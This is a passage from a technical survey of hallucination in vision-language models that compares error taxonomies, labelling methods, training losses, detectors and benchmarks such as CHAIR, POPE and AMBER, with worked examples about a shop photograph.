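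Jin and colleagues' tags mix the two readings. Their definition of a colour error also requires a correctly identified object, yet they tag both the colour and the object as wrong. "Near a lake" relates two things, so their tag for spatial relations would fit it better than their tag for a single object's position. If there is no lake, "object" would fit best. Their models receive this example every time they label an answer, so the inconsistency could affect the labels.

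### Position, number and invented things

Position can be an attribute or a relation. Park and colleagues distinguish the two by the number of objects involved. A door on the left of the image has a position attribute, whereas a mirror above a sink is a relation between two objects. The rule is clear, but ordinary sentences are often ambiguous. "The door is on the left" may mean on the left of the image or to the left of a window mentioned in the previous sentence.

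A wrong count can be an object error, an attribute error or no error at all. A model that reports three cats in a picture of two has added a cat, but a model that reports too few has added nothing. Wang and colleagues' example of a counting error is an undercount, in which a picture of three cats has the caption "two cats playing". If two of the three are playing, the caption is true and only omits a cat. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* avoids having to classify counting errors by testing existence, counting, attributes and position all as object hallucination.

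The attributes of an absent object raise a different problem, which is how to count them. Suppose a model adds "A small red microwave stands beside the toaster" to its description of the shop. Under Park and colleagues' rules, this is a single object error. Someone who labels each phrase separately might find four errors: the microwave, its size, its colour and its position. The rule makes sense because an absent microwave has no real colour to compare with "red". Its drawback is that a detailed invention counts no more than a bare one, although the details may make it more convincing.

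Jiang and colleagues put these elaborate inventions in a separate category, which they call events. They had two models describe 5,000 photographs and asked GPT-4 to compare the descriptions with reference captions and sort the errors. Events made up a much larger share of the errors in descriptions longer than 20 tokens. They conclude that objects, attributes and relations cannot cover all hallucinations, but an event in their sense is an absent object with attributes, relations and actions attached, so it combines familiar errors rather than adding a new kind. *ZINA* (2026), which sorts errors into six types, instead models how errors of different types depend on one another when it generates artificial examples.

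The schemes also define "event" differently. Jiang and colleagues' definition of an event hallucination requires an invented participant, whereas Chen and colleagues use "event" for cases where the model identifies the objects correctly but gets what is happening wrong. If a model describes two people in conversation as shaking hands, the mistake is a scene-level error under Chen and colleagues' definition and a relation error under Jiang and colleagues'.

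These differences show up when a model has to both find an error and name its type. On HalLoc's captions, GPT-5.5 found 85.4% of the object errors and gave nearly all of them the right type. Of the relation errors, it found 64.2% but both found and correctly typed only 31.5%. Part of this gap may come from translating twelve types into three. People have similar trouble. Jin and colleagues' annotators usually agreed that a phrase was wrong but disagreed more about its type.

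### Where reasoning errors begin

A reader needs to know what the model perceived to tell a reasoning error from a perception error. In the example with the $60 total, the output includes both prices, so the model clearly read the tags correctly and added them wrongly. If the output had been only "Together they cost $60", the model might equally have misread a tag.

*MM-THEBench* (2026), a test for models that write out their reasoning, classifies each step as perception or reasoning. A step is perception if it goes from the image or the question to a thought, and reasoning if it goes from an intermediate result to another thought or to the final answer. This separates the two as long as the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

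Perception errors and reasoning errors are easy to confuse when researchers label only the final answer. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a multiple-choice test with separate questions for perception and reasoning. In one of its examples of a reasoning error, the first mistake was perceptual. The model misidentified a tie and therefore concluded that a boy was the father of a baby girl.

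The twelve-type scheme also stretches reasoning to include spatial relations. Jin and colleagues argue that comparing several objects goes beyond direct perception. Yet their prompt defines perception errors as those that one can verify directly from the image. By that definition, errors about most spatial relations would count as perception errors, since anyone can see whether the toaster is to the left of the kettle.

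Two of the reasoning types can occur without ungrounded content. If a user asks for the price of the toaster and the model replies "The kettle costs $20", it has misunderstood the question, but the image supports its statement. Errors of outside knowledge can be purely factual, such as naming the wrong architect. Totals over all twelve types therefore include some errors that are not hallucinations in the sense used here.

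Hallucinations can also be sorted by why the model produced them. For example, it may have followed a language prior, or it may have mixed up two objects' attributes, calling a lemon purple because there is an aubergine in the same picture. These groups don't match the kinds of error, since one cause can produce several kinds and one kind can have several causes.

### How common each kind is

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an early count of errors in free text. Human annotators corrected the false segments in answers that Muffin, an open VLM, gave to about 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0%, actions 5.3% and everything else 6.8%.

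Objects are the largest group here, at 41% of the corrections, but this depends on how errors are classified. If positions and numbers count as attributes, attributes make up 46.8% and overtake objects. Under Chen and colleagues' levels, wrong numbers count as object errors, which raises the object share to 57.7%. Wrong positions would raise it further, to as much as 78.0% if all of them concerned the place of a single thing in the picture.

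The shares also depend on what the prompt makes a model talk about. Suppose that a text makes $n_k$ claims of kind $k$ and that a fraction $e_k$ of them is false. The share of this kind among all errors is then

$$s_k = \frac{n_k e_k}{\sum_j n_j e_j}$$

If a model's description names 20 objects with an error rate of 5% and gives four positions with an error rate of 15%, it will contain on average 1 object error and 0.6 position errors. Objects account for most of the errors even though the error rate is three times as high for positions.

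Something similar probably explains why Yu and colleagues' counts differ from Wang and colleagues' results. With CLIP, the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, Wang and colleagues' model assigned a higher probability to the false caption than to the true one in only 2.0% of cases when the error was an invented object, and in 10% to 11% when it was a wrong position. Object errors can still be the most numerous in free descriptions, because these name many objects. The comparison is rough because the models differ and GPT-4o-mini wrote the false captions, some of which may have been easier to reject.

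Yu and colleagues' data also suggest that the prompt affects which errors appear. Among the corrections, wrong positions were more common than wrong numbers. But on another set of 146 prompts, a mix of long descriptions and short questions, 26.0% of Muffin's answers contained a wrong number and 16.4% a wrong position. The corrections were counted by segment and these errors by answer, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a "how many" question does give a model more chances to miscount.

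In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) report newer models' error rates by kind of error. They tested eight open models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4 sorted the questions by the kind of error they test, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers.

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Average error rate | Range across the models |
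|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 3,493 | 12% | 5–20% |
| Attributes | 1,622 | 8% | 6–11% |
| Relations | 1,720 | 6% | 1–15% |
| Other | 3,165 | 13% | 9–17% |

In the first two rows above, the labels "object" and "attribute" are swapped from the published table of rates to match the list of subtypes, which adds up to 3,493 questions for objects and 1,622 for attributes. A separate breakdown by task, with an error rate of 7% for recognising attributes, also supports this labelling. However, if the published table has only the question counts in the wrong rows, the rates above for objects and attributes should be swapped.

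The rows are also not sharply separated. Questions about existence and counting fall under objects, but other questions about number fall under attributes. Judging by the totals, "Other" includes scenes and actions, along with arithmetic, text and general questions. In the breakdown by task, the models erred on 7% of the questions that required reading text, 21% of those about knowledge and identity, and 47% of those about video and the order of events.

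These are rates per question, so they do not show which kinds would be most common in a free description. About two thirds of the items were yes-or-no questions, and the benchmarks determined how many questions covered each kind. The rates are also averages across models that differed widely. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 0.9% of the relation questions wrong, while LLaVA-Next-8B got 15.3% wrong.

Relations look much harder in Huang and colleagues' test, where questions that required reasoning about them had error rates of 49% for LLaVA-1.5, 50% for mPLUG-Owl2 and 20% for the later mPLUG-Owl3. Across the whole test, the three models erred on 24%, 23% and 14% of the questions, respectively. Recognizing a visible relation and inferring one are evidently different tasks, so a single rate for "relation errors" depends on how much of each a test includes.

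How often each type appears in training datasets is an even weaker guide to the errors models make. In Jin and colleagues' training data, nearly half of the answers contain errors that another model was told to insert and to vary by type. Objects make up 25.5% of the labelled phrases, partly because of those instructions. Fewer than 3% of HalLoc's about 160,000 false answers concern scenes, because few of the source images have a clearly recognisable setting.

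How often a model hallucinates a given kind of content also depends on how the question is worded. *FINER* tested models with questions about several objects, attributes or relations at once and found that they hallucinate when a small mismatch appears among details that are otherwise correct. For example, a model may correctly deny that a picture of a shop contains a microwave, yet accept "a white toaster, a copper kettle and a sign" when part of that description is wrong. *FREAK* reports that leading models hallucinate severely about fine details in realistic images edited to defy common sense, even though scores on simpler tests have levelled off near the maximum.

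## How hallucinations are labelled

Methods for labelling hallucinations differ in the unit they label, the source of the label and the detail it gives. The unit can be a whole answer, a sentence, a segment of a sentence, a word or a token. The label can come from a person, a large general model, a smaller detector trained for the purpose, or a check against a list of the objects in the image. It can be a plain yes or no, or it can give the kind of error, its severity or a correction. These choices matter for training because labelling a whole answer as hallucinated does not show which words were wrong.

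The shop photograph described earlier shows a white toaster, a steel kettle and a woman looking at the kettle. A model might write, "The toaster is red. A man is paying at the till. The shop seems popular." The first sentence gets the toaster's colour wrong, the second describes a man and a till that are not in the picture, and the third is an opinion that the picture neither confirms nor rules out.

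### People who mark and correct segments

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, presented M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 image descriptions with labels on parts of sentences. InstructBLIP, an open VLM, wrote four descriptions for each of 4,000 everyday photographs. Ten people then marked the segments with one of four labels:

- Accurate: the objects exist, and their descriptions and relations fit the image.
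- Inaccurate: an object is missing or wrongly described, or an interpretation is implausible.
- Analysis: a subjective interpretation that has no visual basis in the image.
- Unsure: a last resort when none of the others fits.

In the example, the first two sentences are inaccurate and the third is analysis. Unmarked words count as accurate, so any error the annotators miss is labelled accurate. The annotators had to score at least 85% in a training course, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with each other.

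The analysis label proved useful because a detector that Gunjal and colleagues trained to count analysis as accurate gave such passages very high scores. Using that detector to pick the best of several descriptions of an image would have favoured vague commentary over actual description.

This kind of label marks "red" as wrong without recording that the toaster is white. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues therefore asked annotators to correct each hallucinated segment and leave the rest unchanged. The example might become "The toaster is white. A woman is looking at the kettle. The shop seems popular." The original and corrected versions form a preference pair and differ only where the original was wrong.

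Yu and colleagues argue that correcting an answer is better than asking people to rank two answers. Each answer in a pair may have its own errors, which makes the ranking ambiguous. The two answers also differ in wording and style, and the model may learn from those differences instead of from the errors. Their model, trained on only 200 corrected answers, hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as much ranked data. The ranked data came from another project, though, so the use of corrections may not explain the whole advantage.

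### Large models as annotators

Human labels are expensive. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) put the cost of 16,000 preference pairs at $4,800 with human annotators, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $600 with their own method, HSA-DPO. They first had GPT-4 and GPT-4V label a small set of answers sentence by sentence. For image descriptions, GPT-4 received a list of the objects in the picture and their positions. Each label gives the kind of error, its severity and a reason for both. Severity is 1 for a minor detail, 2 for a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable, and 3 for an error that fundamentally changes the scene.

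Xiao and colleagues then trained an open model on these labels to detect errors in new answers, which LLaVA-1.5 rewrites to remove the errors. A model trained on the pairs of original and rewritten answers mentioned absent objects in 5.3% of its descriptions on one test, compared with 46.3% for the original LLaVA-1.5. Most of this improvement depended on the detector. When LLaVA-1.5 rewrote the answers without the detector's labels, the figure was 42.1%.

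A judge does not have to search for errors if it inserts them itself. In Hal-Eval, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 correct captions and had it insert an object, attribute, relation or event error and record its location. About 30% of the resulting captions did not meet the paper's criteria. A request for a relation error, for instance, may produce a caption with no error or with another kind of error. GPT-4 then cleaned its own data, and a manual check of 100 captions from each of two image sources found 98% and 97% correct. With samples that small, the true rates could be several points lower.

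Park and colleagues built HalLoc's 155,953 samples in two steps. They first collected questions about photographs and paired each with a wrong answer. Some wrong answers borrow a property from another object in the same picture, such as a "glass shelf" in a room with a glass window. Others name things that often occur together, and some are mistakes by real VLMs, which they kept only if three other models all rejected them. In the second step, GPT-4 looked for the place where a correct text answers the question and put the wrong answer there. If there was none, it added a phrase or sentence. It checked the result and could try up to three times.

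This method produces labels for single tokens with little extra work, because the source photographs already have detailed lists of objects, properties and relations. The 55,854 short answers average about one word, and 91% of their text is hallucinated. The 39,237 captions average 58 words, and about 5% of their text is hallucinated.

### Labels on errors that models made

Jin and colleagues combined the two approaches in HalluScope. Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions from six of their eight sources, and Gemini 3 Pro compared these answers with the reference answers. Gemini then inserted three to five different kinds of error into each correct answer and marked the existing errors in each wrong one. The other two sources, M-HalDetect and RLHF-V, already contained hallucinated answers.

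Three annotators then checked the labels on 100 test answers, including the position and kind of each error. They accepted the labels for 80%, 80% and 76% of the answers. The three pairs of annotators agreed in 76%, 74% and 66% of cases. Jin and colleagues emphasise that a majority accepted 86% of the labelled answers, but from these figures, one can calculate that all three accepted only 54%. Two people who each accepted about 80% at random would agree about two thirds of the time, so the least consistent pair did no better than chance. Disagreements about the kind of error explain part of the low agreement.

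*HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) labels only errors that models made themselves. Six open VLMs answered the same 15,341 questions about images, which produced 91,869 usable answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.0 independently marked the hallucinated words, using the image, the question and a reference answer. Their instructions were to mark only the smallest word that carries the error. If an answer describes a white dog as "a black dog", only "black" is marked, whereas HalLoc's rules would mark "black dog". Under the instructions, a detail should not be marked merely because it is hard to verify, so some statements that the image neither confirms nor contradicts may go unmarked.

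The two models marked exactly the same words in 83.3% of the answers. In 8.2% their choices overlapped, and people reviewed only the disputed words. People also reviewed the remaining 8.4%. The 83.3% figure overstates how well the models agree about hallucinations, because 57% of all answers ended up with no words labelled as hallucinated, and the models could agree on those by marking nothing. The published counts imply that when at least one model marked something, the two differed in at least about a third of cases. Errors that both models missed usually reached the dataset without human review.

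### From a label to a training signal

The table applies each form of label to the answer about the shop.

| Label | What training can do with it |
|---|---|
| Whole answer: hallucinated | Use the answer as the dispreferred half of a pair, once there is a better answer |
| Segments: inaccurate, inaccurate, analysis | Lower the probability of the first two and ignore the third |
| Correction: "red" to "white", and so on | Form a pair and give the changed words extra weight |
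| Sentences: severity 1, 3 and 0 | Rewrite the answer to form a pair and weight the dispreferred half by severity |
| Words: "red", "man", "till" | Train a detector, or choose which words to weight |

Gunjal and colleagues' method needs no pairs. For each segment $s$, they calculate how much its probability has changed since the start of training, given everything before it:

$$r_s = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, m, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, m, y_{<s})}$$

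The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta r_s)$ for an accurate segment and $-\log \sigma(-\beta r_s)$ for an inaccurate one. Human annotators found that training with this loss raised the accurate share of the descriptive text from 71% to 83% on 50 new photographs. When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as inaccurate too, the share was 70%. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with analysis, and discouraging that last sentence makes the model keep writing after it has run out of things to describe.

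Yu and colleagues keep the pair but replace the log-probability of each answer with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in u} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in c} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|$$

Here $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of changed ones, and $\gamma$ is 5. The answer about the shop has 15 words, and the correction changes four of them. If each word is one token, the changed words carry $20/31$ of the weight, or 65%, instead of 27%. The benefit appears small. With this weighting, 55.5% of the trained model's answers to 146 prompts contained a hallucination, compared with 57.5% for ordinary DPO on the same corrections, a difference of three answers.

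Xiao and colleagues multiply the log-ratio of the dispreferred answer by $S$, the average severity of its sentences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m)} - S \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, m)}\right]\right)$$

In the example, $S = (1 + 3 + 0)/3$, or about 1.33. If the invented man were the only error in a description of six sentences, $S$ would be 0.5, and the dispreferred answer would count half as much as in ordinary DPO. Xiao and colleagues use the average so that long answers don't get high scores merely for their length. But averaging also means that training discourages a serious error less strongly when the description is long and otherwise correct.

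The factor also means that training's opposing effects on the words that begin both answers cancel only if $S$ is 1. With $S = 1.33$, training slightly lowers the probability of the correct words "The toaster is". The method still did slightly better than ordinary DPO on the same pairs, with absent objects in 5.3% of descriptions instead of 6.7%. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether random severities would have had a similar effect.

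### How well detectors find the errors

Gunjal and colleagues' detector correctly classified 79% of sentences and 84% of segments as accurate or inaccurate. The segment task was easier in one respect, because the detector received the correct segment boundaries. With analysis added as a third class, the figures fell to 71% for sentences and 77% for segments.

Jin and colleagues report results for HalLoc's captions by kind of error. The first figure in each cell is the share of errors the model found, and the second is the share it both found and named correctly.

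| Detector | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% / 65% | 42% / 24% | 15% / 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% / 81% | 68% / 50% | 52% / 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% / 84% | 73% / 56% | 64% / 32% |
| HalluScope-8B | 92% / 91% | 87% / 58% | 88% / 60% |

HalluScope-8B is Qwen3-VL-8B trained on Jin and colleagues' labels. Training evidently helped it most with relations. It is still poor at detecting calculation errors, with an F1 score of 15.8 on the group's own test, compared with 63.7 for GPT-5. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong items that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 100.

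On HalluWord, a detector has to find individual hallucinated words, which make up only 8.5% of the words. The table shows F1 averaged over the answers of five VLMs.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Low token probability | 25.8 |
| HalluScope-8B | 41.7 |
| HalLocalizer, the detector design from HalLoc, retrained | 53.3 |
| Best probes on the models' internal vectors | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with a prompt only | 57.6 |
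| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a prompt only | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on HalluWord's labels | 70.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with a prompt only | 70.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has an advantage here because it was one of the two annotators, although it had the reference answers only when labelling. The low score for token probability shows that models often assign high probability to false words.

Shi and colleagues break the results down by the subject of the question, which roughly indicates the kind of error. Their trained version of Qwen3.8-27B scored about 80 on both counting and text in the image, but only 59 on size and 60 on shape. Part of the reason may be that a wrong number or letter is easy to trace to one word.

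### Whether written errors are easier to find

Written errors seem easier to find than errors that models make, but the published comparison exaggerates the difference. Shi and colleagues trained a probe on the internal vectors of one VLM and mapped another VLM's vectors onto them, so that the same probe would work for both. On short HalLoc texts with written errors, F1 averaged 84.9 across all 30 combinations of models. On HalluWord, the average for each source model was between 49 and 54.

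Much of this gap comes from how common the errors are. About 28% of the words in those HalLoc texts are hallucinated, and when errors are common, a smaller share of a detector's flags are false alarms. The probe that Shi and colleagues trained on LLaVA-1.5 and applied to InternVL2-4B had an F1 of 86.0 on HalLoc and 55.6 on HalluWord, where it flagged 67% of the hallucinated words and about 6% of the correct ones. If it flagged the same shares of hallucinated and correct words in text where 28% of the words were hallucinated, its F1 would be about 73, which accounts for more than half of the gap.

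The remaining 13 points may be because GPT-4 inserted HalLoc's errors, which may stand out from the surrounding text in ways that a model's own errors do not. But the HalLoc probe was also trained on about six times as many answers, and the questions and images were different.

HalluScope-8B shows a similar pattern. It found 89% of the written errors in HalLoc's captions but scored only 41.7 on HalluWord. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 89% doesn't account for false alarms. HalluScope-8B also learned to mark phrases of up to about five words, and HalluWord counts every correct word in such a phrase as a false alarm. A fair test would compare written and natural errors on the same images, with the same units and the same number of errors.

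### Where labels go wrong

A model that judges images can flag errors that aren't there. Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4V on segments that people had labelled. It caught 98.7% of the hallucinated segments, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were actually wrong. These figures and its overall accuracy of 63.3% imply that it flagged nearly four in five of the correct segments. On another test with a different prompt, GPT-4V was right about 81% of the time, so its accuracy depends heavily on the prompt and the data. In a detect-and-rewrite method, false alarms cause the rewriting step to remove true details from the preferred answer, and training then teaches the model to leave them out.

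GPT-4V also had trouble locating Jiang and colleagues' event errors, while an open model they had trained for the task located them reliably. The test data came from the same annotation method as the open model's training data, which favours that model. The two were close on 50 photographs with human judgments, where the trained model's scores correlated with people's at 0.47 and GPT-4V's at 0.42, but GPT-4V was slightly ahead on a measure that uses only the ranking.

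Checking an answer against a written reference avoids errors caused by a judge misreading the image, but introduces errors when the reference is incomplete. If the reference for the shop image lists a toaster, a kettle and a woman, a judge that relies on it will reject a correct mention of the sign. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on one common test because the reference texts were incomplete, so they used human judges. Gunjal and colleagues found that GPT-4 penalised correct descriptions and missed hallucinations when it worked from captions and object positions. In HalluWord, the annotating models had to check details missing from the reference against the image, which helps only to the extent that they identify those details correctly.

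Finally, most counts ignore how serious an error is. With a yes-or-no label on the whole answer, a description that gets a toaster's colour wrong counts the same as one that invents a man. A count of hallucinated words under HalLoc's rules gives the wrong colour twice the weight of the man. Severity scores address this, but they depend on what the reader needs. Xiao and colleagues give a wrong colour as an example of a less important error, which is reasonable for a toaster but not for a pill or a traffic light.

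## How hallucination rates are measured

A hallucination rate combines many labels into one number for a model. Some tests count the objects a model mentions in a free description of an image that are not in the image. Others count its wrong answers to questions such as "Is there a microwave in the image?"

The two methods can rank models differently. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) tested nine VLMs both ways. In free descriptions, an average of 11.5% of the objects LLaVA mentioned were not in the image, compared with 13.6% for MiniGPT-4, another early open model. But when asked about an object that was not in the image, LLaVA correctly answered that it was absent only 4.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for MiniGPT-4.

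### CHAIR and the fixed list of objects

The usual measure for free descriptions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. It has a version per object (or "instance") and a version per caption (or "sentence"):

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

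Suppose a model writes four captions that mention 20 objects in total. Three of these objects are not in the images, and they appear in two of the captions. Then $\text{CHAIR}_i = 3/20$, or 15%, and $\text{CHAIR}_s = 2/4$, or 50%.

The counting software turns plurals into singulars, maps synonyms to COCO's 80 object names, so that "player" becomes "person", and has rules for compounds, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if either COCO's labels or the photograph's human-written captions include it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source led to higher rates because the software then counted some correct mentions as hallucinations. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables", and people often leave objects out of their captions.

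CHAIR misses many errors because it checks only a fixed list of 80 kinds of object. For example, it finds no errors in the earlier answer about the shop photograph: "The toaster is red. A man is paying at the till. The shop seems popular." The toaster is in the picture, and CHAIR doesn't check its colour. "Man" is counted as "person", and the picture contains a person, the woman looking at the kettle. The till isn't checked because tills are not on the list.

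Object HalBench, another common test of detailed descriptions, also relies on COCO's labels and shares these limits. *AMBER* uses its own list and averages differently, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. CHAIR and Object HalBench pool the objects from all images before dividing, while AMBER calculates a rate for each image and averages the rates. If the four captions in the example mention 2, 4, 6 and 8 objects, and three of those 20 objects are false, the pooled rate is 15% regardless of which captions contain the errors. The averaged rate is 25% if the 2-object caption has one error and the 4-object caption has two, but about 10% if the 6-object caption has one and the 8-object caption has two.

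### Length, prompts and coverage

A longer description has more chances to go wrong. If each mention is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, a caption with $n$ mentions contains at least one false object with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each object mentioned in a caption is hallucinated independently with probability $p = 5\%$, the chance that the caption contains at least one hallucinated object is 23% for five objects and 64% for twenty. The per-caption rate can therefore nearly triple when captions mention more objects, even if the model's accuracy on single objects stays the same.

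Small changes to the prompt can also change the measured rate. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image" and found a false object in 32.7% of the captions. With "Provide a brief description of the given image", the captions grew by about 40% and the rate rose to 62.7%. The per-object rate also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so the extra text was less accurate as well. LLaVA's per-object rate was slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's with the first prompt and slightly higher with the second.

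A model can therefore improve its score by writing less. Suppose the four photographs in the example contain 40 objects from the list. The table shows how the scores change as the captions get shorter.

| Captions | Objects mentioned | False | Per object | Per caption | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 3 | 15% | 50% | 17/40 = 42.5% |
| Cut to about half | 11 | 1 | 9% | 25% | 10/40 = 25% |
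| Two obvious objects each | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 8/40 = 20% |

The captions in the last row have perfect CHAIR scores, even though the model is no better at recognising objects. Only the coverage score shows that these captions mention fewer of the objects in the image.

Real methods make this trade too. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods that intervene while a model writes, without retraining it. The per-caption hallucination rate and the share of real objects mentioned had a correlation of 0.73 on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and 0.70 on AMBER. Methods with fewer hallucinations tended to mention fewer of the things in the picture. Six methods are too few for a precise estimate, and two of them, CAAC and CEI, lowered the CHAIR rate without losing coverage, but none improved both. The study did not test preference training, which may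 behave differently, but its results are a good reason to distrust any hallucination rate reported without a coverage figure.

### POPE's questions about absent objects

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the dependence on length. Its most common version takes 500 COCO photographs with at least three labelled objects each and asks six questions per photograph in the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three of the objects are present and three are absent. The test has three variants, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

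- Random: any of the 80 kinds that the photograph lacks.
- Popular: the kinds most frequent in the whole collection that the photograph lacks.
- Adversarial: the missing kinds that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

For a photograph of a table with plates and cups but no fork, a question in the random variant might be about a zebra, one in the popular variant about a car, and one in the adversarial variant about a fork. The adversarial questions are usually the hardest because a model that relies on learned associations will tend to answer that the fork is there.

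POPE's main score is F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. Half of the questions ask about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent, so a model that always says "yes" gets 50% accuracy. Its F1 is still 66.7, because half of its "yes" answers are right and it misses no object that is present. MultiModal-GPT scored 66.68 on the random variant this way. A model with an F1 in the sixties on POPE may therefore not be using the image at all.

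POPE also measures only errors about whether an object is present. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) adds questions about colour, material and shape. When the wrong alternatives were chosen at random, LLaVA answered 81% of the object questions correctly but only 67% of the attribute questions. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 86% and 72%. InstructBLIP's accuracy on attributes fell to 64% when the wrong attributes were taken from other objects in the same image, such as asking whether a road sign near a green tree is green.

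### AMBER's four scores and three kinds of question

AMBER covers both free descriptions and questions. People labelled its 1,004 photographs with 337 kinds of object, along with their attributes and some of their relations. They also listed absent objects that a model might be tempted to imagine in each scene. Let $R$ be the listed objects that a description mentions, $A$ the objects in the image and $H$ the tempting absent ones. The scores for one description are

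$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}, \quad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}, \quad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|},$$

and Hal, which is 1 if the description contains any false object and 0 otherwise. Cog, short for cognition, is meant to show whether a model imagines the things that a person would.

Suppose the labels for the shop photograph are toaster, kettle, woman, shelf and sign, and the absent object that a model is likely to hallucinate is a microwave. A description that mentions a toaster, a woman and a microwave has a CHAIR of 1/3, a Cover of 2/5, a Hal of 1 and a Cog of 1/3.

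The published results show why one needs several of these scores. GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR of the nine models, 4.6%, yet 30.7% of its descriptions contained a false object, compared with 23.6% for Qwen-VL. GPT-4V also mentioned 67.1% of the objects in the images, while Qwen-VL mentioned only 49.4%. Someone who looked only at Hal would prefer Qwen-VL, although a larger share of the objects it mentioned was false. The combined "AMBER Score" doesn't solve this problem because it leaves out coverage. It averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 from the questions, so terse descriptions can raise it.

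Of the questions, 4,924 are about existence, 7,628 about attributes (states, numbers and actions) and 1,664 about relations. The existence questions all name absent objects, so a model that always answers "no" gets them all right. Some attribute and relation questions have the answer "yes", so the model's errors on those would show in its overall accuracy. The relation questions only ask whether two objects are in direct contact. They could detect the claim that the woman is holding the kettle, but not the claim that the kettle is to the left of the toaster.

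The software that extracts objects from descriptions also makes errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that it may mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit, or count "water bottle" as a mention of water.

### Matched images and model judges

HallusionBench tests models with questions about matched images. For example, given one photograph of a yellow banana and one of a green banana, a model that relies on its language prior would get one of the colours wrong. A separate GPT-4 model scores the answers.

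MMHal-Bench relies on a judge for the whole assessment. According to Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4V compares the model's answer with a human answer and a list of objects, then gives a single score for both hallucination and informativeness. The judge can penalise any kind of error, but a higher score may mean either fewer errors or more information.

| Test | Errors it can count | Errors it misses |
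|---|---|---|
| CHAIR and Object HalBench | Absent objects of the 80 COCO kinds | Other objects, and all attributes, relations, text and reasoning |
| POPE | Absent objects of the same kinds, if the model accepts them when asked | The same, and anything that the model invents unprompted |
| AMBER, descriptions | Absent objects from a list of 337 kinds | Attributes, relations, text and reasoning |
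| AMBER, questions | Absent objects, wrong attributes, false claims of contact | Other relations, text and reasoning |
| HallusionBench | Wrong answers about matched images | Errors on points that the questions do not raise |
| MMHal-Bench | Any error that the judge notices | Errors that the judge overlooks |

How reliable an automatic judge is depends on how it scores answers. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared four automatic measures with human annotators. A GPT model that graded each answer from 0 to 10 agreed with the annotators in 80% of cases. Agreement was only 62% and 64% for two measures that split answers into single claims and checked each one.

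Their general hallucination rate, which combines a GPT judge with text matching, matched human judgments 74% of the time. It flagged 90.5% of the answers that people considered hallucinated, but its F1 of 68.3 implies that people accepted about 45% of the answers it flagged. The measure therefore probably overstates hallucination rates, and it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a given model hallucinates.

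### Errors in the COCO labels

POPE treats COCO's labels as the truth, but many are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the questions officially answered "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. COCO's annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had been inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already reported similar problems, including a plate labeled "bowl" and a case where even people could not tell whether a table was a dining table.

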